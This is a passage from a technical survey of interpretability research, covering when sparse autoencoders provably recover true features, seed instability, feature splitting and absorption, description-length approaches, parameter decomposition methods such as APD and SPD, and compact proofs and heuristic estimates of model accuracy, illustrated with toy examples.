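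The code can also be ambiguous even when the dictionary is right. Because $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$, adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves $x$ unchanged. The values (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) produce identical activations, so no decoder can determine from $x$ which of them produced it.

### Conditions for provable recovery

Proofs of recovery have to exclude cases like these. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does so by assuming that features are extremely rare. It analyses an SAE that has no L1 penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, and no two feature directions have a positive dot product, the true directions become the unique optimum as the probability that a feature is zero approaches 1. In that limit, almost every input has at most one active feature,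 so the problem with pairs does not arise.

At most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can satisfy the condition on dot products, so the result covers at most two features per dimension, far fewer than the exponential number that Garg and colleagues allow.

Cui and colleagues also state that when the directions form regular shapes such as the triangle, the true directions minimise the reconstruction loss at any level of sparsity, even in an SAE with spare latents. The triangle is in fact a counterexample. Four latents that point both ways along two perpendicular axes reconstruct every point of the plane exactly, while the true directions reconstruct pairs of features at half length. The axes can be rotated slightly so that none of the four latents points along a true direction. This counterexample doesn't undermine their broader conclusion that SAEs generally fail unless features are extremely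 sparse, and if anything strengthens it.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several active features per input. They require that:

- the number of active features per input stays below a constant;
- a feature's average value is not too small when it is active;
- different directions are nearly perpendicular;
- no feature often accompanies another.

More precisely, the last condition requires that, among the inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the share on which feature $j$ is also active be well below $1/\sqrt{m}$ for every pair of different features. Given these conditions and at least as many samples as features, the smallest set of features that explains the data is unique, up to order, scale and a small error. In simulations with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 1/16, the proportion of features recovered dropped sharply as the largest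 share for any pair approached 1/16.

Real concepts are unlikely to meet this condition. With a million features, it requires that no feature appear in even one in a thousand of the inputs that contain another feature. But "animal" appears in every input that contains "dog".

Chen and colleagues also prove that a particular training procedure finds the features, which is a stronger result than showing that the features are an optimum. The proof assumes random directions and a simplified, very wide SAE. For 256 features, with three active at a time with equal strength, the bound is about a million latents. The simulated SAE had 2,048, so the theorem seems to require many more latents than the method needs.

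*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) sets a weaker goal than recovering the true features. It defines an SAE as identifiable if two independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from order and sign. Checking this doesn't require knowing the true features, and it is a minimum requirement because two different dictionaries can't both be the true one. The paper proves that identifiability holds, up to errors that vanish as the reconstruction error does, if the combined set of directions active on any two inputs is nearly orthogonal and the active features vary enough from input to input. In particular, two random inputs must sometimes share feature $i$ and no other. "Dog" fails again, because any two inputs that share it also share "animal".

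In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), Tang and colleagues report another result of this type. They show that only the true features minimise an approximation to the loss, and the approximation is valid when features are sparse enough. The table compares the conditions in the three papers above with those in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026).

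| Result | Active features | Directions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | almost never two at once | no positive dot products | the whole distribution |
| Chen and colleagues | a bounded number, rarely the same pair | dot products near zero | at least $m$ samples |
| Nelson and colleagues | at most $k$, in varied combinations | nearly perpendicular on observed combinations | unlimited |
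| Peng and colleagues | at most $k$, in every combination | no $2k$ of them nearly cancel | every possible input |

Sample size gets the least attention. Three of the four results assume unlimited or nearly unlimited data, so researchers can't use them to determine how many activations to collect.

### A uniqueness theorem and its assumptions

Peng and colleagues' theorem is the most general of these about rival dictionaries, because a rival may differ from the true one in size and in sparsity. It defines an $(m, k)$-dictionary as a matrix $D$ with $m$ unit-length columns, together with a rule that gives every input a non-negative code with at most $k$ non-zero entries. The matrix must also satisfy

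$$\lVert Dv \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ non-zero entries},$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This prevents small groups of directions from cancelling out.

The theorem makes three assumptions.

1. Some $(m, k)$-dictionary, with matrix $D$ and codes $f$, gives $x = Df$ exactly on every input.
2. The codes are rich. For every set of $k$ features, look at the inputs on which no feature outside the set is active. No finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of their codes.
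3. A rival $(m', k')$-dictionary, with matrix $B$ and codes $u$, also gives $x = Bu$ exactly on every input. It is efficient, which means that at least one of the following holds: $m' = m$ and $k' = k$; or $k' < k$; or $m' < m$ and $k' < 2k$.

Then $B$ and $u$ are the same as $D$ and $f$, except possibly for the order of the features. So no valid dictionary has shorter codes than the true one, and a smaller dictionary has to use at least twice as many features on some input.

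Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with a person who always sees a tree beside a pavement and invents one word for the two together. To describe a tree on its own, the person then needs two words, the invented one and another meaning "without the pavement". The invented word saves no words once the situations vary enough.

The triangle does not meet the theorem's condition when two features can be active at once. Then $k = 2$, and the vector $v = (1, 1, 1)$ has three non-zero entries, which is within the limit of four, but $Dv = 0$.

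Nobody has exhibited an exact sparse dictionary for real activations. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. With activations scaled to unit length, the mean squared error was between 0.15 and 0.18, depending on the type of SAE, whereas an exact dictionary would give zero. This doesn't refute the exactness assumption, because the true dictionary could have far more than 4,096 elements.

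The richness assumption can't hold literally, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, and so finitely many codes, which all lie on a finite number of lines through zero. At best, the assumption idealises a very large set of inputs. It also requires every combination of features to occur. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, there are about $10^{96}$ combinations, including some where "dog" is active without "animal".

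The condition on cancelling can't be checked directly, since $D$ is unknown, but there is some evidence from learned dictionaries that it may not hold. According to Nelson and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that trained SAEs often contain a direction and its near-opposite, which sum to almost zero. Nelson and colleagues also measured how far groups of directions that compete on the same input are from being perpendicular, using the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products, which are all 1 for perpendicular directions. For a standard SAE on Pythia-160M, the mean squared deviation from 1 was 0.18, so a typical eigenvalue was off by about 0.4. The guarantees depend on the worst deviation, which is larger.

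Peng and colleagues test the theory's predictions rather than rely on its assumptions being true. Under a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, SAEs of increasing size approximately recover more and more of the true features, starting with the most common, if the sparsity is set appropriately and the data are well behaved. So the features of a small SAE should mostly reappear in larger ones.

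Researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features, depending on the pair. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions of greatest variance, found no shared features for most pairs and never more than 15%.

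These successes support the theory, because a method that invented arbitrary directions would be unlikely to pass such tests. But agreement among SAEs could also come from shared biases. In the triangle example, training on singles and pairs pushes every SAE toward the same six directions.

### Different seeds, different features

The simplest test of recovery is to run the same method twice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The pattern held across several layers, three language models and two datasets. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

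Such percentages depend on what counts as the same feature. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, pairs the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize their total similarity. It pairs them separately by encoder and decoder directions, and counts a feature as shared if both pairings agree and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, so even shared features can differ considerably.

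The 30% and Peng and colleagues' 70% don't necessarily conflict. The 30% comes from comparing large dictionaries with each other, and the 70% comes from checking whether the features of a small dictionary survive in larger ones. If SAEs recover common features first, the small dictionary's features should be stable, and most of the variation between seeds should be among the rarer features of the large one. The two studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

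Nelson and colleagues tried to remove the causes of instability with three changes. They let latents take negative values, so that one direction can represent both a concept and its opposite. They also added a penalty that pushes competing directions closer to perpendicular, and replaced the one-step encoder with a five-step one. They compared runs with different seeds by the average cosine similarity of matched directions, and by the overlap of the active latents on the same input (the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either).

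| SAE | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active latents | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| + negative values | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| + perpendicularity penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| + five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data generated from a known dictionary, the full method is almost perfectly stable. Some of the gain from negative values is built into the synthetic data, because its codes contain negative values that a standard SAE can't express. On the language model, only the first change clearly helps. With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 corresponds to about 23 shared latents and 0.63 to about 31. The full method is slightly less stable there than the standard SAE, although it reconstructs the activations best.

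Directions are more stable than codes throughout, and Nelson and colleagues prove that codes can vary even when the dictionary is fixed. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. In the triangle, the codes (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2, 0) give the same reconstruction, but only the first activates the third latent. A researcher who reads an explanation off the active latents needs stable codes, so comparing dictionaries alone is too lenient a test.

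### Splitting and absorption

A recovered feature should also not depend on how many latents the researcher chooses. In practice, however, a broad feature in a small SAE often "splits" into several narrower ones in a larger SAE.

Leask and colleagues questioned whether SAEs of any size give a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. They found that the lists are incomplete by stitching, which combines latents from SAEs of different sizes. They also trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The latents of a large SAE were often combinations of latents from a smaller one, so they weren't atomic.

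Geometry alone doesn't determine which latents are the real units. In the six-direction dictionary, a meta-SAE could correctly express $-d_3$ as $d_1 + d_2$, but it could equally express $d_1$ as $(-d_2) + (-d_3)$, which makes the true feature look like the compound.

Absorption is a related failure, in which a general latent stops responding to cases that a more specific latent covers. Absorption lowers the SAE's training loss. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, and every input about a dog has both features at value 1. The true code for a dog uses two latents, with activations that sum to 2. A dictionary with $a$ and the unit vector along $a + b$ needs only one latent for a dog, with activation $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and still reconstructs every input exactly. The latent for $a$ now means "animal other than a dog". Someone who used it to detect animals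 would miss every dog, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

Peng and colleagues argue that large enough SAEs with suitable sparsity should recover general and specific features together. They tested three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species) and found that recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest sizes, with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. In some cases the general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew, then returned at larger sizes. This suggests that some of the splitting that earlier work reported disappears in larger SAEs. However, these results only compare sizes, so even the best one could miss part of the hierarchy.

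### Recovering subspaces instead of directions

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared SAEs from 96 seeds and separated the features that reappear across seeds from those that rarely do. For one seed's unstable features, it found the few directions that capture most of their variation, then measured how much of the variation among another seed's unstable features those directions capture. The directions were an accurate approximation for the other seeds too. The paper concludes that the unstable features change from seed to seed mostly because each seed learns different combinations of directions within the same low-dimensional subspace.

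The triangle is a small example of this. The three true directions, the six directions and the four axis directions give different sets of features, but each set spans the same plane. A specification could therefore require subspaces where single directions aren't identifiable, and two runs could then produce the same answer. But a subspace has no preferred axes, so finding it doesn't reveal which concepts the network represents separately within it, and the purpose of looking for features was to find those concepts.

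## Parts of a network defined by the shortest description

For the three directions in a plane, the SAE training loss favoured a wrong dictionary of six directions, because it charges for active latents and nothing for extra dictionary entries. The minimum description length (MDL) principle charges for both. Among the accounts that reproduce the data to within a chosen error, it selects the one that takes the fewest bits to state. For a dictionary of features, the number of bits is

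$$L(\text{dictionary}) + \sum_{x} L(\text{code for } x).$$

One states the dictionary once, and then a code for each input $x$ that lists the active entries and their strengths.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this principle to SAEs. In one of their examples, a layer has two on-or-off features, A and B. One dictionary has a latent for each feature, while another has three latents that are never on together: "A without B", "B without A" and "both". Either dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly.

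If a latent is on with probability $p$, the best code needs an average of $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits to state whether it is on. The table assumes that A and B are each on for half of the inputs.

| | Two latents: active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: active | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B unrelated | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| A and B together on 45% of inputs | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1.57 |

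The split always lowers the number of active latents, and therefore the sparsity penalty. It lowers the number of bits only if A and B occur together often enough to justify a latent for "both". In the triangle, if the three single features and the three pairs are equally common, describing an input takes 3 bits with the true directions and 3.9 bits with the six directions.

The extra dictionary entries add little to the description length. At 7 bits per number, one more direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions adds 5,376 bits, or about 0.005 bits per input over a million inputs. Nearly all of the penalty on splitting comes from the codes, and that penalty depends on coding each latent separately. A code for whole combinations would need 2 bits with either dictionary when A and B are unrelated, because the four combinations are equally likely. Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate codes because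 people need to understand one feature without checking all the others, a claim that doesn't follow from information theory.

Counting bits can also discourage absorption. Suppose half of the inputs contain an animal and a quarter contain a bird. Separate latents for "bird" and "animal other than a bird" take 1.62 bits. Stating whether there is an animal and, if so, whether it is a bird takes 1.5 bits and keeps the general "animal" feature intact, although more latents are active on average.

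For real SAEs, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the upper bound $L_0(B + \log_2 D)$ on description length, where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $D$ the dictionary's size and $B$ the number of bits per value. A published SAE for GPT-2 with 65 of 25,000 latents active needs about 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the raw activations. This comparison overstates the SAE's advantage because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance. They also trained SAEs of different widths on handwritten digits, all to the same reconstruction error. The SAE with the shortest description had latents that looked like pen strokes, while wider SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits and narrower ones had latents that looked like small fragments. They did not test whether choosing an SAE this way works on a language model.

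### From activations to weights

Activations are the results of a network's computation, and the weights carry it out. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore look for the shortest description of the weights that a network uses on each input. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the full list of weights $\theta$ as a sum of parameter components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as long as $\theta$ itself. The components must meet three requirements:

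- They sum to the network's weights. (Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, which is a different property from the faithfulness of a circuit.)
- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any one input.
- Each is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it can write to.

The triangle gives a small example. Let $W$ be the matrix with columns $d_1, d_2, d_3$. The network $y = \max(0, W^\top W x)$ stores and reads out the three features as before, and returns (1,0,0) on the input (1,0,0). Let $P_c$ be the matrix that keeps column $c$ of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere. The three matrices sum to $W$, each has rank one, and $P_1$ alone gives the right output on (1,0,0). Singular value decomposition, the standard way to break up a matrix, cannot produce these three matrices, because $W$ has rank 2 and the method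 returns at most two parts.

Braun and colleagues derive the requirements on number and simplicity from a count of bits. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and stating its strength takes $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank. The cost of an input is then

$$\sum_{c \text{ active}} \Bigl(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l} \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})\Bigr),$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is the part of component $c$ in layer $l$. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that a name costs 10 bits, and two rank-one pieces are each active on 10% of inputs and both active on 8%. With $\alpha = 8$, keeping them apart costs 3.6 bits per input and merging them costs 3.1. With $\alpha = 32$, keeping them apart costs 8.4 bits and merging them 8.9. The number of parts therefore depends on $\alpha$, which Braun and colleagues describe as controlling the resolution of the decomposition. At $\alpha = 0$ everything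 merges into a single component, the network itself. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one.

Gradient-based training can't minimise ranks and counts directly, so APD minimises a substitute:

$$\Bigl\lVert \theta - \sum_c P_c \Bigr\rVert^2 + \beta\, D\Bigl(f(x \mid \theta),\, f\bigl(x \mid \textstyle\sum_c s_c P_c\bigr)\Bigr) + \alpha \sum_c s_c \sum_l \lVert P_{c,l} \rVert_p^p.$$

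The switch $s_c$ is 1 for the components with the largest effect on the output, as estimated from gradients, and 0 for the rest. The researcher fixes the average number of active components, $k$, in advance. $D$ measures the difference between the full network's output and the output of the active components. The last term raises each singular value of each active matrix to a power $p$ of at most 1 and adds up the results, which favours low rank.

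Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models for which they thought they knew the right parts. The first is a larger network similar to the triangle network, and its parts should be the columns of $W$. The second has 50 hidden units and computes 100 functions of the form $x_i + \max(0, x_i)$, so each function has to share units with others. APD found roughly one component per function. The third model spreads the 50 units over two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, though more of them mixed two functions than in the second model.

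APD is impractical for larger networks because every component takes as much memory as the whole network and the results are sensitive to $k$. When $k$ was slightly above the average number of active functions, APD spread some functions over several components. When $k$ equalled that average, more components combined two functions.

### Random masks as a test of removal

APD tests a decomposition by removing all the inactive components at once. Braun and colleagues describe a meaningless decomposition that could pass this test. Its components are a set of expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but unrelated to how that network works, plus a last component equal to $\theta$ minus their sum. The components sum to $\theta$, and a single expert reproduces the output on each input. But leaving half of an inactive expert in place would change the output, which would not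 happen if the expert were really an unused part of the network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, build such partial removals into training. Their method (SPD) works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices $U_c V_c^\top$, called subcomponents. There can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.
2. For each subcomponent, train a very small network to predict its causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Zero means that one can remove the subcomponent on input $x$, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
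3. Draw a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1, and multiply the subcomponent by the mask $m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$.
4. Run the masked network and compare its output with the original's.

In the triangle network, the importances for the input (1,0,0) are 1, 0 and 0. The masks leave $P_1$ unchanged and shrink $P_2$ and $P_3$ by random amounts. The readouts become $1$, $-r_2/2$ and $-r_3/2$, so the output is (1,0,0) for every draw.

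The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}$ is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}}$ is the change in output when all layers are masked at once, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{layerwise}}$ is the change when one layer is masked at a time. The last term penalises importance. Without it, the method could assign full importance to every subcomponent on every input and never remove any.

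| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions: length of recovered columns (ideal 1) | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions: the same | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | failed | 5 + 2 subcomponents |
| 100 functions, 50 units: input weights | about one part per function | 100 parts, one per function |
| 100 functions, 50 units: output weights | about one part per function | a single part of rank 50 |

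The model with the added identity matrix, which passes the stored features on unchanged, tests for feature splitting. A dictionary of activations could represent this step with one latent per feature, or many more. SPD used two of the 20 subcomponents available for the matrix, the fewest that can sum to it.

In the triangle example, splitting the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix into one part per feature does not shorten the description. The split is $\tfrac23(d_1d_1^\top + d_2d_2^\top + d_3d_3^\top)$. On the input (1,0,0), the first part alone gives an output of 2/3, while the network gives 1, and the other two parts supply the missing 1/3. All three parts are therefore important, whereas two parts along the coordinate axes would be enough.

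The last row of the table is less reassuring, because both methods' answers for the output weights depend on their settings. Braun and colleagues had concluded from APD that there was one mechanism per function. Bushnaq and colleagues later attributed that conclusion to a badly chosen $k$, and say they were originally unsure what the right answer was. SPD also splits the output weights into about one part per function if $\beta_3$ is too high, but the masked network then reproduces the original's output poorly, which is a sign of the problem.

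### Extension to language models

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed all 24 non-embedding matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They use random masks and also adversarial ones, which an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. The optimiser can mask only the supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

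About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up being used, and an average of 205 were active at each position in the text. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| What runs | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
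| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition thus accounts for most of the model's behaviour as measured by loss, but the active parts alone perform only as well as the model did early in training. The decomposition does worse on the adversarial test. After 20 steps of optimising the masks, the divergence between the two models' predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, a complete breakdown. By the strict definition, many "unimportant" subcomponents therefore cannot be removed in every combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, which leaves open how strong an attack a correct decomposition should withstand.

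The evidence on splitting is better. The number of subcomponents active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available ranged from half to four times the original. Transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested.

The parts also don't always match the units that circuit searches usually start from, such as attention heads. One attention head in the model mostly attends to the previous word, and the usual description would attribute this behavior to the head. The decomposition instead found a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent words in all the heads that had attended to them.

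*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) trains parameter decompositions for larger models, up to Qwen-3-8b, with as many as 36,864 components and an average of 32 active.

### What researchers still choose by hand

Which description is shortest depends on the language used, and here the language consists of sums of weight vectors. Braun and colleagues call the assumption that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in this way "parameter linearity", and say that whether real networks satisfy it is an empirical question. If a network doesn't, the shortest sum may not correspond to any of its mechanisms.

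Each method measures simplicity differently. APD penalises rank layer by layer, so it may penalise a computation spread over two layers more than the same computation in one. Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores layers but don't have one. SPD fixes the rank of every subcomponent at one. The 2026 method keeps this rule and adds a penalty on frequent use, because a rank-one matrix can still combine several unrelated mechanisms. A subcomponent that is fully important at 64 positions in a batch incurs a penalty of $64\log_2 65 \approx 385$. Eight subcomponents that are each fully important at 8 positions incur a total penalty of $64\log_2 9 \approx 203$. The penalty therefore favours splitting, and the masks have to prevent it from going too far. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cautions that this penalty and the other losses it uses may not be optimal choices.

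The weights on the loss terms are also set by hand, and the output-weights example shows that they can change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that $\beta_3$ needs much less precise tuning than APD's $k$, which required knowing the number of active components in advance. They add that in an ideal setting, any positive $\beta_3$ should make the intended decomposition the best one. Decompositions would then be ranked first by the accuracy of the masked network, and the penalty would matter only between equally accurate ones. The ideal setting requires noiseless training, exact arithmetic and inactive mechanisms that have no effect on the output.

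That last condition is doubtful for networks in superposition, where Braun and colleagues expect inactive mechanisms to contribute a little noise. Somebody then has to decide how small an effect counts as none, and they do this by setting $\beta_3$. The reply also assumes the rank-one language, so even in the ideal setting it would show only that the answer doesn't depend on $\beta_3$.

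## Explanations judged by the proofs and estimates they support

An explanation of a network can also be judged by whether it lets people determine a fact about the network, such as its accuracy, with less computation than running the network on every input. A decomposition of the network's weights can be short and still not reveal how often the network gives the right answer.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations this way. The fact to prove is a lower bound $b$ on a network's average score:

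$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(l, M(t))\bigr] \ge b.$$

Here $t$ is a random input, $l$ is its correct answer, $M$ is the network, and $f$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A proof consists of a program that computes $b$ from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the program's result never exceeds the true average. The argument is short compared with the computation, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

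A proof that the network's accuracy is at least 0% needs no computation but is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An explanation is valuable if it leads to a short proof with a bound close to the true accuracy. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview with the lead author, presents this as a benchmark for interpretability. These proofs bound accuracy over every input, whereas Hadad and colleagues' verifier compares a circuit with the network near given inputs.

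### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no multi-layer perceptron. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. The $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs are few enough to check all of them.

The attention head gives each number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, and the order of the numbers hardly matters. On the input (5, 12, 60, 58), the number 60 therefore gets about 12 times the weight of 58, or 92% of the total, and the network outputs 60.

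The brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on every input. The "cubic" proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of wrong numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone. To show that the network is right on (5, 12, 60, 58), it is enough to check inputs in which 5 and 12 don't both occur, such as (5, 5, 60, 58) and (12, 12, 60, 58). These inputs contain at most three different numbers, so the number of cases is on the order of $64^3$ instead of $64^4$.

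"Sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They bound parts of the computation separately and add the bounds, but the result can be very loose. Suppose the network's margin of victory is $f + g$, where $f = 10y$ and $g = z - 10y$, and $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The sum is $z$, so its minimum is 0, but the separate minimums are 0 for $f$ and −10 for $g$, which gives a bound of −10. To tighten the bound, the proof can move the average of $g$ over $z$, which is $0.5 - 10y$, into $f$. Then $f$ becomes 0.5, what remains of $g$ is at least −0.5, and the bound is 0. Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick. They know where to apply it because their study of the network showed which parts vary with which numbers.

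| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

The last column counts the numbers one still needs to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the proof's claims about its structure. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs.

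The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by only a further factor of 16 and loses another 25 points. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found the same trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. They also found that, at a fixed length, the bound's tightness depends on how accurate the understanding behind the proof is. For example, some proofs assume that a number's attention score depends only on its size, and their bounds tend to be tighter for networks that come closer to satisfying this.

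### Why small errors accumulate

Researchers searching for circuits have to choose replacement values for the parts they remove. A proof must instead assume that the unexplained parts take the values that do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation.

That assumption makes the proven bound much looser when there are many unexplained parts. Suppose 100 leftover terms each raise or lower the output by 0.1. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1 in size. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and the total is 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but a proof that doesn't use information about the signs can't rule one out.

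In the transformers, the attention scores come from a product of several matrices. This product is close to a very simple matrix, because its strongest direction is about 620 times as strong as the next. The individual matrices are also close to simple ones, and approximating each of them separately would save computation. But a proof must then allow for the worst way the small errors could combine when the matrices are multiplied. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound on accuracy trivial. Multiplying out the matrices would show the actual error, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation.

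Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They acknowledge that they couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the network.

Later work has extended the approach or addressed its main difficulty. Jaburi's talk, also called *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, draws on a follow-up case study of networks that learned group operations, a family that includes addition modulo 113. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using renormalisation, a framework from physics for working out which fine details affect a system's large-scale behaviour. They hope to bound the influence of the details that an explanation discards. This is a research agenda and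 not yet a result.

### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the compact proofs work, doesn't expect proofs to scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published alongside the paper, argues that a proof has to account for every way a network's parts might interact, even incidentally. It also points out that a lack of structure is hard to prove in general. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit occurs a tenth of the time.

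*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out ARC's alternative, which is to assume a lack of structure until someone points some out. A heuristic estimator is an algorithm $G$ that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$, and returns an estimate $G(Y \mid \Pi)$. Each argument describes some structure that bears on $Y$. A further argument can move the estimate in either direction, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone adds. The presumption of independence is the default rule for products. It estimates the average of $XY$ as the average of $X$ times the average of $Y$, unless there is an argument to the contrary.

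Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how this works. About 1 in 20.7 numbers near one billion is prime. If we presume that $n$ and $n+2$ are prime independently of each other, the chance that both are is $(1/20.7)^2$, or about 1 in 430. But primes of this size are all odd, and if $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$, which doubles the estimate to 1 in 215. A prime $n$ also leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3, and if the remainder is 1, then $n+2$ is a multiple of 3. So $n+2$ avoids being a multiple of 3 only half the time, compared with two thirds of the time for numbers in general. This lowers the estimate by a quarter, to about 1 in 286. Similar arguments for 5, 7 and larger primes bring it to about 1 in 325, which agrees well with actual counts, even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

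ARC observes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. When they find that a neuron for detecting curves feeds into a later one, they conclude that the later neuron detects curves too, without first proving that no other neuron cancels the signal. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, Gabriel Wu's heuristic explanation estimates the leftover errors instead of bounding them, and its estimate of accuracy is much closer to the true value than the proofs' bounds are.

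The estimate is not guaranteed to be right. If the 100 leftover terms all pushed the same way for a reason nobody had noticed, the estimate would be wrong and nothing in the calculation would reveal it. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure makes this unlikely.

### Counting surprise in a Boolean circuit

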